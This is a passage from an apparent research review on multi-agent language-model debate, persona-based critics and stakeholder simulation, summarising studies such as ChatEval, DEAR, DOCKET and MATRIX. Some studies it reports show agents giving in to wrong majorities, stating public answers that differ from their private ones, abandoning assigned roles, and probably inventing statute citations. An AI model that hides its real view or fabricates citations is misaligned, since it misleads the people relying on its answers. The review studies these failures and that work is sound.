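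A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. When two copies of the same model disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so an agent that stops favouring its peer is no more likely to pick the right answer than before. Accuracy would improve only if removing the names led agents to examine the arguments more closely.

Reading fewer peers has little effect on conformity. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents on GSM-Hard matched the majority 69.4 per cent of the time when each read two peers and 73.4 per cent when each read nine. Debate was less accurate than self-correction in both cases.

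Mixing models is another possible remedy. Okawa found that variety among agents reduces the drift towards a biased consensus, and Wu and colleagues found that it helped with logic puzzles. The results in *The Cost of Consensus* are less favourable. On GSM-Hard, debate in a team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7 per cent, while debate among Qwen agents alone scored 58.8. Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0 per cent, compared with 39.3 and 20.7 when each debated only copies of itself, but on MMLU-Hard they scored 14 points lower than Ministral alone. Each mixed team had only one run of 100 questions per test. A designer who knows which model is strongest risks losing accuracy by adding weaker ones.

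Giving the strongest agent more influence does not always make the group more accurate. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports debates in which a strong agent speaks after two weak ones. When a prompt made the strong agent less agreeable, its influence on the result was 68.4 per cent and the group's accuracy was 68.1 per cent. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well raised the strong agent's influence to 71.4 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly to 67.2 per cent. The strongest agent is sometimes wrong, and very agreeable partners are less likely to correct it.

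A more selective method should discourage agents from following a wrong majority while helping them to follow a correct one. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tries to do this with DEAR, which regulates the relationships between debaters as the state of the group changes. The table compares DEAR with ordinary debate among agents using Qwen3-8B. Harmful conformity is the rate at which agents in a correct minority adopt the majority's wrong answer, and beneficial conformity is the rate at which agents in a wrong minority adopt the majority's correct answer.

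| Test | Accuracy, ordinary → DEAR (%) | Harmful conformity (%) | Beneficial conformity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5 → 94.0 | 43.3 → 12.5 | 65.2 → 84.2 |
| MATH-500 | 76.3 → 85.0 | 51.4 → 18.3 | 73.9 → 82.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.0 → 93.3 | 22.5 → 14.2 | 74.5 → 94.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8 → 80.8 | 41.7 → 18.3 | 79.3 → 86.7 |

Unlike the independence prompt, DEAR reduced harmful conformity without suppressing corrections. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by only half a point, since ordinary debate already solved most of the problems. The gains were largest on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, which the paper classes as outside the method's original distribution. The paper compares DEAR only with other debate methods, so it does not show whether DEAR would beat a vote among agents that had revised their answers independently.

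## Critics with assigned expert roles and personalities

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and converge on one answer. Giving each copy a different persona is an easy remedy, but it works only if the persona changes what the critic detects.

### What a role can and cannot change

A prompt such as "You are a statistician" makes the model more likely to produce words about samples and comparison groups. The critic is then more likely to look at those parts of an answer, describe them in a statistician's vocabulary and judge them by a statistician's standards. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, which store what the model learned in training, so a persona can't add knowledge the model lacks.

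In an invented example, a firm asks a model whether to send all 50 of its sales staff on a course that costs €400 per person. The staff who volunteered for the course last month sold 20 per cent more than those who didn't. The model answers that the course raises sales by 20 per cent and that training everyone would cost €2,000, so the firm should go ahead.

| Role | Criticism |
|---|---|
| Statistician | The staff on the course volunteered, so they may have been keener sellers already. One month of sales is also too little to go on. |
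| Accountant | Fifty places at €400 cost €20,000. The answer also never compares the cost with the profit on the extra sales. |

Each critic finds a serious fault that the other misses. A critic without a role might have found both, since the model can multiply and draw on information about volunteers under any persona. If the training company closed last week, after the model's training ended, neither role will supply that fact. A role can also represent people affected by the decision, such as the staff who would have to attend.

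### One model writing all the parts

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, had a single model write an entire meeting. Their method, Solo Performance Prompting, has three steps:

1. The model reads the task and lists the participants it needs. One is always an "AI Assistant", who leads. The others can be experts, such as a film enthusiast, or members of the intended audience, such as a ten-year-old child.
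2. The participants share what they know and suggest how to approach the task.
3. The leader drafts an answer, asks the others for criticism and revises, repeating this until every participant is satisfied.

The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples, and the model chooses the personas itself. It writes all the parts in a single reply, so each critic reviews a draft the model has just produced. Tsui found that models are worst at detecting errors in text they have just written in the same reply.

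Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three tasks. The first was to write a story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and a program counted the correct answers. The second was a version of the word game Codenames, in which GPT-4 gave a hint for a set of target words and then, as the other player, guessed the targets from the hint. The third was a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The table gives the scores as percentages.

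| Method | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Plan or steps first | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| One round of self-revision | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

Personas improved most on the best alternative in the ten-question stories, which included about 77 more correct answers out of 1,000. On the logic puzzles, writing out steps without personas produced most of the improvement, and the remaining 2.5 points were five puzzles out of 200. Self-revision did badly at Codenames because GPT-4 tended to change hints that were already good, much as the models in Huang and colleagues' study abandoned correct answers.

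The gain on the stories may come more from recalling the facts before writing than from the personas. In one example, a persona who is a fan of the singer Jay Chou names the last song on Chou's second album before the leader begins to write. With a plain prompt, the model has to recall the song while writing the story. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the personas by having the model answer the trivia questions without them before writing the story.

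GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B, two weaker models, did not benefit from the method. Wang and colleagues compare this to children, who start pretend play only at the age of two or three. They also suggest that a model must be good at following instructions to carry out such a long procedure. These results are from 2023, and newer models have since overtaken both.

### Evaluators with different roles

A role may matter more when there is no single right answer, such as when judging which of two replies is better. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a panel of referees to make such judgments. All the referees run on the same model, but each prompt describes a different character. In the standard version, they speak in turn, each reading what the others have written, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree. After two turns, a majority vote decides.

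In a published transcript, three referees compare two lists of ways to deal with stress. Alice prefers the more detailed list. Bob objects that an overwhelmed person may want the shorter one, and Carol thinks both are equally good. The panel ends in a tie, which was also the human verdict.

The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with one reply from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority of three human annotators. Each annotator agreed with that majority 69 to 76 per cent of the time. To test whether the roles mattered, Chan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 agents that all had the same description, that of an annotator on a team of referees.

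| Method | Correct (%) | Questions out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.8 | 43 |
| Two agents, same role | 53.8 | 43 |
| Two agents, different roles | 60.0 | 48 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that diverse roles are essential, but their evidence is a difference of five questions, which could easily be chance. With GPT-4, the panel with different roles beat a single agent by two questions, 51 to 49.

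The comparison also can't show that the content of the roles matters. Chan and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so two agents with the same prompt would write nearly the same thing unless one had read the other's response. Almost any difference between the prompts would have added some variety. A stronger control would give the agents differently worded prompts without personas.

Whether the agents spoke in turn mattered about as much as their roles. Three agents scored 60 per cent when they spoke in turn and 55 per cent when they wrote at the same time, which was only one question better than a single agent. Accuracy peaked at 62.5 per cent with three or four roles and fell with five. Extra turns brought no clear gain.

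### Expert personas and factual questions

Many users start a prompt with "You are an expert in [field]", hoping for more accurate answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested this with 162 personas and 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. The personas were 112 occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. The current version covers nine open models from four families, including Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024.

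Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question. Zheng and colleagues estimated each persona's effect on accuracy with a regression that allowed for differences between models. No persona was significantly better than the control. Most had no significant effect, and some reduced accuracy, such as an ecologist with the Mistral model. More personas reduced accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller Llama-3 model, while the Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters were insensitive to all 162 personas.

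Personas from the question's field did slightly better than the others, so a role can shift an answer in a sensible direction, but the effect was too small to be of much use. Telling a model who its audience was also worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which would be surprising if personas helped by making the model take on an expert's knowledge.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports the trade-off named in its title and proposes PRISM, a system that applies a persona only when the request calls for one. Search Engine Journal describes research with the same pattern, in which models with more training in following instructions gained the most in safety and tone from a persona and lost the most factual accuracy. This trade-off would be a problem for a panel of critics because a persona could make a mistaken objection sound more professional,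 and Hao and colleagues found that plausible but faulty reasoning misled many of the agents they tested.

### One better answer or a wider search for faults

These accuracy tests measure whether a persona improves a single answer. Designers of critic panels usually need to know whether a set of personas finds more faults between them than the same number of plain critics. That can be true even if a persona doesn't improve a single answer. Suppose an answer contains ten faults, and two panels review it with these invented results.

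| Panel | Faults found by each critic | Different faults found in total |
|---|---|---|
| Three plain critics | 5, 5, 5 | 6 |
| Three critics with roles | 4, 4, 4 | 9 |

Every critic with a role is worse than a plain critic, but their panel is better because its members overlap less. In general, if critic *i* finds a given fault with probability *pᵢ* and the critics miss faults independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

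1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

Personas are useful to a panel of critics to the extent that they make the critics less likely to miss the same faults. If three critics each find 40 per cent of faults independently, they find about 78 per cent together, but if they always miss the same ones, they find only 40 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best persona separately for each question raised accuracy significantly, but much of this apparent evidence for wider coverage seems to come from having many attempts. The choice requires the answer key, and 162 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A model with only a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each of 162 independent attempts would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being right at least once. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best persona without the key, their methods often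 did no better than picking one at random.

A fair test of coverage would give both panels the same number of critics and tokens, then count the distinct real faults each finds. It would also have to count false alarms, because a critic told to look for statistical errors may report one in a sound answer. *ChatEval* comes closest to this design, but it measures agreement with human preferences, so it can't show whether the referees noticed different things.

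### How groups lose variety

When critics with different roles discuss a problem and produce one text, their differences may disappear in the process. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using groups of agents that wrote AI research proposals. In the main experiments, three agents using DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic and produced one proposal. Each type of group completed 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, for a total of 1,000 proposals.

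They measured variety mainly with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different proposals a collection contains. A program converts each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar every pair is. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of proposals, the score is:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

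Ten identical proposals score 1 and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of collections without knowing their origin, and the score matched the students' majority judgment 87 per cent of the time.

The table shows the score for five types of group, calculated both over all proposals together and as an average of the scores within each topic.

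| Group | Members | All topics together | Within a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Early-career researchers | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| Leader-led | A senior expert who directs junior agents | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Vertical | Senior, mid-career and early-career researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| Naive | Senior researchers with no distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| Interdisciplinary | Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

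The paper's appendices imply two incompatible values for the naive group within a topic, so it could rank as either the most varied group or the least. The low score of the experts from different fields is more relevant to persona-based critics, because these experts' prompts gave them the most clearly distinct expertise. Their neuroscience proposals repeatedly covered multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while the early-career groups also proposed work on attention, memory replay and alternatives to standard training methods.

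Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to rank combined with how the group is organised. In leader-led sessions, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" about 61 per cent of the time and openly disagreed less than 1 per cent of the time. Some of this comes from following instructions, since the leader assigned each collaborator a subject. When all agents discussed as equals, those labelled senior scored 3.02 on average and those labelled junior 2.89, so an expert label alone did not reduce variety. But an explicit leader can't be the whole explanation, because the interdisciplinary group, which is defined by its members' different fields, scored about as low as the leader-led one.

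Greater variety also came with slightly lower judged quality. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, gave the interdisciplinary proposals 8.50 out of 10 overall and the early-career ones 7.88, though it rated the early-career ones as more workable (7.95 against 6.42).

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the average score within a topic only slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report a fall in efficiency from 1.03 to 0.47. That ratio is hard to interpret because each session yields one proposal regardless of the number of agents, and nearly all of the fall comes from dividing by a larger number.

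Chen and colleagues found that models wrote less varied proposals when they were more strongly aligned, meaning trained to follow instructions and human preferences. They describe GPT-5.1 as heavily aligned and compare its score of 1.66 in interdisciplinary groups with 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3. Elsewhere they give DeepSeek-V3's score for these groups as 2.20, which would shrink the gap from 46 to about 25 per cent. In early-career groups the two models scored about the same, 2.87 and 2.76. The models also differ in many ways besides alignment, so the comparison can't establish alignment as the cause.

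Other changes had larger effects. For GPT-5.1, having agents write independently before they talked raised the score from 1.66 to 2.53. A format in which every agent read the whole discussion scored higher still, at 2.82, which seems to conflict with the paper's warning about dense communication. Giving the three interdisciplinary experts different underlying models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) raised their score from 2.20 to 2.94. This suggests that mixing models added variety that the job titles had not, although the mixed groups covered only five topics.

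All these scores compare the final proposals of separate sessions, so they don't measure how much the agents within a session disagreed. A panel of experts could raise a wide range of objections and still reach a similar compromise every time. This is a reason for designers of critics to record each critic's objections before anyone merges them.

### Devil's advocates and real dissent

A designer who worries about easy agreement can assign one agent to oppose the group. Organisations have long done the same with people, by appointing a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared how such role-players and people who really disagreed affected the number and quality of solutions people produced. Only some groups knew whether the devil's advocate privately held the assigned view. According to Ozan Varol's (2018) summary of the research,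 groups with an appointed devil's advocate did little better than groups with no dissenter, and only genuine dissent led to more and better solutions.

Sincere and assigned dissent have different effects even when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case with group members whose arguments were scripted. The dissenter's words were identical whether participants believed the dissent was sincere or requested by the experimenter. Nemeth and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to bolster their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that real disagreement stimulates thought and that people can't properly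 argue with someone who is pretending.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research showing that people playing an assigned role struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and that their colleagues may come to dislike them for constant opposition. Being disliked is not a problem for an AI agent, which makes it an attractive substitute. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) adds a "catfish agent" to groups of medical agents to disrupt silent agreement. It adjusts the agent's interventions to suit the complexity of the case, and adjusts the agent's tone to avoid derailing the discussion.

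Language models may respond to dissent for simpler reasons than people do. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measures how often a model gives in when other agents present a wrong answer. When three agents agreed on the wrong answer and the model saw their messages as tool output, it gave in 97.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with a dissenter who gave the right answer and reasons for it cut this to 44.3 per cent. The rate was 55.3 per cent when the dissenter only stated its disagreement and the right answer, and 67.5 per cent when it argued poorly. Most of the benefit therefore came from breaking the unanimity, which an assigned role could also do. But these dissenters were always right, whereas a devil's advocate has to oppose the group even when the group is right. The same sensitivity to dissent would then lead agents towards wrong answers.

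A model may also fail to play its assigned role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned models to give charitable or critical readings of political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make models stop playing the charitable role. Mistral Large tended to abandon the role, while Claude Sonnet sometimes argued the opposite side. Models kept to the critical role more reliably. A panel could therefore assign an advocate to each side and still produce arguments for only one.

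*Silent Dissent* (2026) hints that giving in to a majority and following an order differ inside a model. It uses questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the country in which a person was born, before the final answer. When agents yielded to a majority, their internal activations still represented the intermediate fact behind their own answer. The measure of that fact was between 0.48 and 0.79 across four models before any discussion, but when a coordinator ordered agents to state the other answer, it fell to 0.25 for one model and 0.04 or less for the other three. An agent ordered to take a position may therefore do less of its own reasoning about the question, although this experiment ordered agents to agree with others, not to oppose them.

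None of these experiments repeats Nemeth's comparison using language models. An experimenter could do so by showing agents the same dissenting message and telling half of them that its writer had been instructed to disagree. A second test could use the same questions to compare the arguments of agents that reached a minority answer themselves with those of agents assigned to defend it.

Real disagreement may already exist in a group without anyone voicing it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for an answer to share with the group and, in a separate query, for one that nobody else would see. Their mathematical model uses three rates:

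- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often such an agent then adopts that answer privately as well.
- *γ* is the net rate at which agents that see open dissent move from wrong answers to right ones.

A small minority with the right answer grows only if open dissent corrects agents faster than silence converts them, or (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*. This holds when *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the minority grows as long as agents hide their disagreement in less than about 55 per cent of cases.

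Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on problems in which each agent held different clues. Discussion helped less as withholding rose above the threshold, and instructing agents to answer honestly increased the gain from discussion. In a further experiment with four models, forcing agents to state their private answers raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private.

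## Critics who speak for the people affected

Some questions have no single correct answer. If a city asks a model whether to cap rents, a critic can check the arithmetic in the answer, but no calculation settles how much tenants' security should count against landlords' income. Criticism can still improve the answer by pointing out whom it would harm and whom it overlooks. Some designers use stakeholder personas for this, each representing a group that the decision affects. Expert personas seldom made factual answers more accurate, but stakeholder personas are meant to raise objections that the first answer missed.

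### From affected groups to objections

In an invented example, a clinic asks a model how to reduce missed appointments, and the model recommends charging patients €20 for each one. Stakeholder critique of this answer takes four steps:

1. The designer or the model lists the groups that the decision affects. A group that nobody lists gets no critic.
2. For each group, the designer writes a persona that describes its situation and interests.
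3. Each critic reads the answer in a separate conversation and writes its objections. This keeps the critics from adopting one another's views.
4. The model revises the answer to meet the objections that are compatible and reports the rest as open conflicts.

| Persona | Objection |
|---|---|
| Patient who works irregular shifts | My employer changes my hours at a day's notice, and I can't get through by phone to cancel. |
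| Patient on the waiting list | Every missed appointment makes me wait longer, so €20 is too little. |
| Receptionist | Patients will argue with me at the desk about whether they owe the fee. |

Online cancellation and a written list of exemptions would meet the first and third objections. The shift worker and the patient on the waiting list would still disagree about the size of the fee. If the model chose a compromise without saying so, the clinic wouldn't learn that it had a choice to make.

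### A medical diagnosis assistant

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) use stakeholder personas to assess the risks of AI systems. One of their cases is an assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery. They asked GPT-4o for three groups of users, three groups of people subject to the system's decisions, and three groups affected indirectly. GPT-4o listed surgeons, radiologists, nurses, family doctors, patients who need surgery, patients with a chronic illness, patients with an acute injury, patients' families and healthcare administrators.

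The personas are a few words long. The description of the system begins with a phrase such as "surgeons using" for a group of users, and ends with a phrase such as "that impacts family members" for the other groups. Risk Atlas Nexus, an IBM tool that runs on a language model, selects from a fixed catalogue the risks that apply to each description. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's output, Yadav and colleagues reworded each description in six ways, for example by changing the punctuation or the word order. They ignored rewordings for which the tool selected no risks, and kept a risk for a group only if the tool selected it for all the others.

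Across all nine groups and all rewordings, the tool selected 47 different risks. In the study, a risk counts as a conflict when at least one group keeps it and another doesn't. This happened for 10 of the 47 risks, or 21 per cent. The rates were higher for a fraud detection system (20 of 30 risks) and a self-driving vehicle (14 of 25).

The 47 risks for the medical assistant include any that the tool selected even once, for one rewording of one group's description. No group keeps a risk selected only once, and the study counts that as agreement, so the low rate doesn't mean that the nine groups shared 37 worries.

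The same rule can also make noise look like conflict. Suppose the tool selects a given risk 99 per cent of the time, whatever the group. If the results are independent across rewordings and groups, the chance that it selects the risk in all six rewordings for one group is 0.99⁶, or 94 per cent. For all nine groups, the chance is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58 per cent. The study would record a conflict in about 42 per cent of such cases, although the group made no difference. Running the procedure on nine copies of one group would show how much conflict comes from wording alone.

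The explanations may be more useful than the counts. A second tool, GloVE, writes a rule for each group and risk, with reasons to see a risk in an IF clause and considerations against it in a DESPITE clause. Yadav and colleagues compare one group's IF clause with another's DESPITE clause. If the two have similar meanings, the groups have probably considered the same fact and drawn opposite conclusions. For example, one group may see no risk as long as a human reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. The developer then knows to check how many errors the review catches. But a model produced all the views, so they reflect the model's associations with words such as "nurses", which may differ from what nurses think.

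### Acting out the consequences

Critics can also react to events that follow from an answer. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, describe MATRIX, a system in which one model plays every part in an imagined scene. (A monopolylogue is a play with a single performer.) Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model's first answer gives instructions. The scene would then develop as follows:

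1. The model creates a character for the user, characters for other people involved, such as the neighbour, and objects such as the router. It divides its answer into actions for the user's character.
2. The user's character takes the first action. A moderator, which is the same model with another prompt, checks whether the action is possible, records it and notes the harm it could do.
3. The moderator decides which characters could notice the action. The neighbour might find that the connection has become slow without knowing why. Characters react to what they notice, and the user's character goes on to the next action.
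4. The scene ends when no character has anything more to do, or when the user's actions stop making sense. The moderator summarises the scene, and the model uses the summary to criticise and revise its first answer.

MATRIX bases its critique on the consequences of one particular request, whereas *Constitutional AI* starts from a principle written in advance. MATRIX also differs from the debates of Du and colleagues, where every agent answers the same question. The neighbour in MATRIX only has to say how it would react, not how to answer the user.

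Simulating a scene for every request is slow, so Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the revised answers and the scenes so that it could answer without a simulation. They report that their method beat more than ten others on four benchmarks, and that in 875 user ratings, a tuned model with 13 billion parameters did better than GPT-4 on alignment with human values. These results date from early 2024, and both models are now old. Users rated the final answers, so the ratings don't show whether the imagined neighbours behaved like real ones. Pang and colleagues state that the method draws out knowledge of social norms that the model already has. If a group's concerns rarely appear in the training data, the character representing it will probably have little to say.

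### Software and models for group perspectives

*Plurals* (2024) is a software package for building groups of this kind. It can generate personas from the American National Election Studies, a survey of the US public. The user chooses a structure that determines which agents read one another's answers, and can add a moderator that summarises the exchange. Separate instructions govern how each agent uses what it reads, with templates based partly on theories of democratic deliberation. A designer could therefore have the same tenants and landlords exchange views in several ways and compare the results.

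*Modular Pluralism* (2024) represents different communities by pairing a large general model with smaller models, each trained on text from a particular community. This training can add knowledge of a community that a persona prompt can't supply. The paper reports improvements on several models and datasets, but acknowledges that large collections of text from a specific community may be hard to gather. A model trained on one community's text may also miss what is particular to people who belong to several communities at once.

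### Seven personas and real public comments

When US federal agencies propose a regulation, they publish it and invite public comments before making it final. The comments record what different groups said about the same proposal. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and built a test from 558 rulemakings.

Five models read the provisions of each proposed rule and predicted the comments the public would submit. The general prompt already told them to consider the perspectives of industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts. In the persona version, the models answered seven separate prompts, writing as a company or trade association, a labour union, an advocacy organisation, an expert organisation, a state or local government, a law firm and an individual citizen. Each persona briefly described the group's usual concerns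 and evidence. The union persona, for example, focused on worker safety, job protection and fair labour standards. Spangher and colleagues then pooled the seven sets of comments.

The researchers scored the results by comparing claims, which are single points about specific provisions. For each model claim, a program found up to three human claims about the same proposal that were closest in meaning. GPT-4o-mini then classified each pair as making the same point, making related points, concerning different things or taking opposing sides. Only pairs that made the same point counted as matches. In a blind check of 52 pairs, human judgments agreed with GPT-4o-mini's on 86.5 per cent.

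Precision is the share of the model's claims that match a human claim, and coverage is the share of human claims that match one of the model's. Suppose people made 50 claims about a rule and the model made 40. If 8 of the model's claims match 15 of the human ones, precision is 20 per cent and coverage is 30 per cent. The table gives average scores for the general prompt and for the seven personas pooled.

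| Model | Claims written | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14,584 → 55,358 | 20.5 → 21.0 | 27.0 → 53.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26,139 → 84,490 | 19.6 → 19.8 | 40.4 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5 | 29,183 → 92,485 | 18.1 → 20.3 | 37.8 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30,112 → 16,653 | 30.3 → 32.5 | 33.3 → 45.6 |

The pooled personas covered more of the human claims than a single prompt did on all four models. But the personas used seven prompts per rule instead of one, and the three GPT models wrote more than three times as many claims with them. Each claim can match at most three human claims, so a longer list has a higher maximum score. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the extra coverage to the number of claims.

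Llama-3.3-70B is the exception. With personas, it wrote about 45 per cent fewer claims but still covered 12 points more. This is the study's best evidence that personas broaden criticism, but it comes from one model, which may have repeated itself more under the general prompt. Running the general prompt seven times would show how much of the gain comes from extra attempts.

Even with low precision, the models' unmatched claims could be good, since a critic might identify a harm that no commenter mentioned. Between 55 and 63 per cent of the models' claims addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a new point about it. The kinds of argument are more concerning. With the general prompt, 60.3 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims were procedural, such as complaints that a provision was unclear, compared with 15.7 per cent of human claims. Arguments from values made up 4.5 per cent of its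 claims and 26.6 per cent of human claims, while arguments from experience made up 0.8 and 5.8 per cent. Only 5.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims opposed a provision outright, compared with 30.4 per cent of human claims. A critic that nearly always suggests amendments is unlikely to show a designer that a group would reject the whole plan.

### Stance, substance and stereotype

A persona can sound like a member of a group without raising the group's concerns. A union persona that reproduces what unions say should match real union claims more often than other groups' claims. Spangher and colleagues found that personas matched their own group's claims at 1.04 to 1.15 times the rate expected by chance and other groups' claims at 1.03 to 1.07 times, so they were barely better at representing their own group than any other.

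The personas changed which side a model took. When GPT-5 and a real union commented on the same thing, GPT-5 agreed with the union 76 per cent of the time when writing as a government and 51 per cent when writing as an individual. The persona affected GPT-5's position much more than its choice of arguments.

Such output can easily pass for a faithful account because models are good at the form of a public comment. Even without personas, 65 to 82 per cent of their ways of arguing and features of style matched those in human comments. Prompts can also exaggerate these features. GPT-style comments written without special instructions cited a statute in 1.0 per cent of claims, compared with 15.9 per cent for human comments. When models were told to ground comments in law, their rate rose to 85.8 per cent, and Spangher and colleagues think the models probably invented the citations.

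They conclude that the models lack information about what each group wants to say. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its precision from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent, more than personas did, but lowered its coverage from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini's precision rose by less than two percentage points. Facts from past comments may help a critic make more realistic points without helping it find a wider range of them.

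Most of the models agreed with unions less than with any other group, but they may be taking the typical commenter's side rather than showing a bias against labour. The paper's main text describes the models as less favourable to unions than human commenters are, but Spangher and colleagues withdraw much of that claim in an appendix. When they compared human claims across different rules from the same agency, the claims agreed with unions 14 per cent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 per cent. Taking the typical commenter's side would still be a fault in a stakeholder critic, because its purpose is to voice objections that most people don't share.

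Using one persona per group also hides disagreement within the group. About 67 per cent of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority, but only 35 per cent of individuals' comments were mainly about the environment, their most common concern. At these rates, two randomly chosen law-firm comments would share a main concern nearly half the time, and two comments by individuals less than a quarter of the time. Spangher and colleagues ran each persona only once per rule, so their results don't show whether repeated runs would produce similar variety.

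Describing individuals in more detail is one way to represent variety. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 profiles from US census data and added personality traits, values and habits. To test whether models could play these people, they recruited 80 participants and assigned four to each of 20 profiles. GPT-4's choices between answers agreed well with the participants', with Cohen's kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

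But the participants were also imitating the profiles. If GPT-4 and a participant are both given a retired farmer's profile and choose the same answer, their agreement may reflect an accurate picture of retired farmers or a shared stereotype. Researchers could tell which only by asking retired farmers. Castricato and colleagues also cite earlier research in which individual values sometimes predicted preferences better than group membership did, so even an accurate picture of the average farmer could be wrong about many farmers.

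### What the final agreement hides

Once stakeholder critics start to discuss an answer, they may agree because someone made a good argument or because one of them dropped a valid objection. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measures of how a group reaches its conclusion. Each agent states its view of a proposal on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and explains it. A judge model scores each explanation from 0 to 1. Four measures describe the course of the debate:

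- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of view, with each change multiplied by the score of its explanation.
- Responsiveness is how often an agent moves closer to the others' previous average view, also weighted by the score of its explanation.
- Influence asymmetry shows how far a few agents dominate. An agent gains influence when another moves closer to its previous view, again weighted by the explanation. If *pₐ* is agent *a*'s share of all influence and there are *A* agents, asymmetry is 1 + (Σ *pₐ* ln *pₐ*)/ln *A*. It is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one agent has it all.
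- Balance is high when disagreement shrinks gradually. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the agents' views, and a reversal is a switch between shrinking and growing disagreement. The formula is (1 − largest fall in one round ÷ total fall) × (1 − reversals ÷ possible reversals).

In an invented example, agents representing tenants, landlords and the city council debate a rent cap twice. Their views appear as numbers, in that order.

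| Debate | First answers | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −2, 0 | −2, −2, −1 | −2, −2, −2 |
| B | 2, −2, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both debates end in full agreement. If every explanation gets the top score, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Debate A | Debate B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Responsiveness | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Influence asymmetry | 0.49 | 0.05 |
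| Balance | 0.29 | 0.50 |

In debate A, the tenants' agent abandons its position in a single round and the landlords' agent never changes its own, so asymmetry is high and balance is low. Engagement is higher in debate A than in B because the tenants' agent's complete reversal counts as a large change. The engagement score would be lower if the judge noticed that the reversal had no good explanation, so the measure depends on the judge model's ability to recognise a poor reason.

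Pitre and colleagues tested whether each measure detects the fault it was designed for. When they told agents not to change their positions, engagement fell by 81 per cent. When they made one agent dominate, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83 per cent, and when agents agreed too early, balance fell by 76 per cent. In each case, the other measures fell less.

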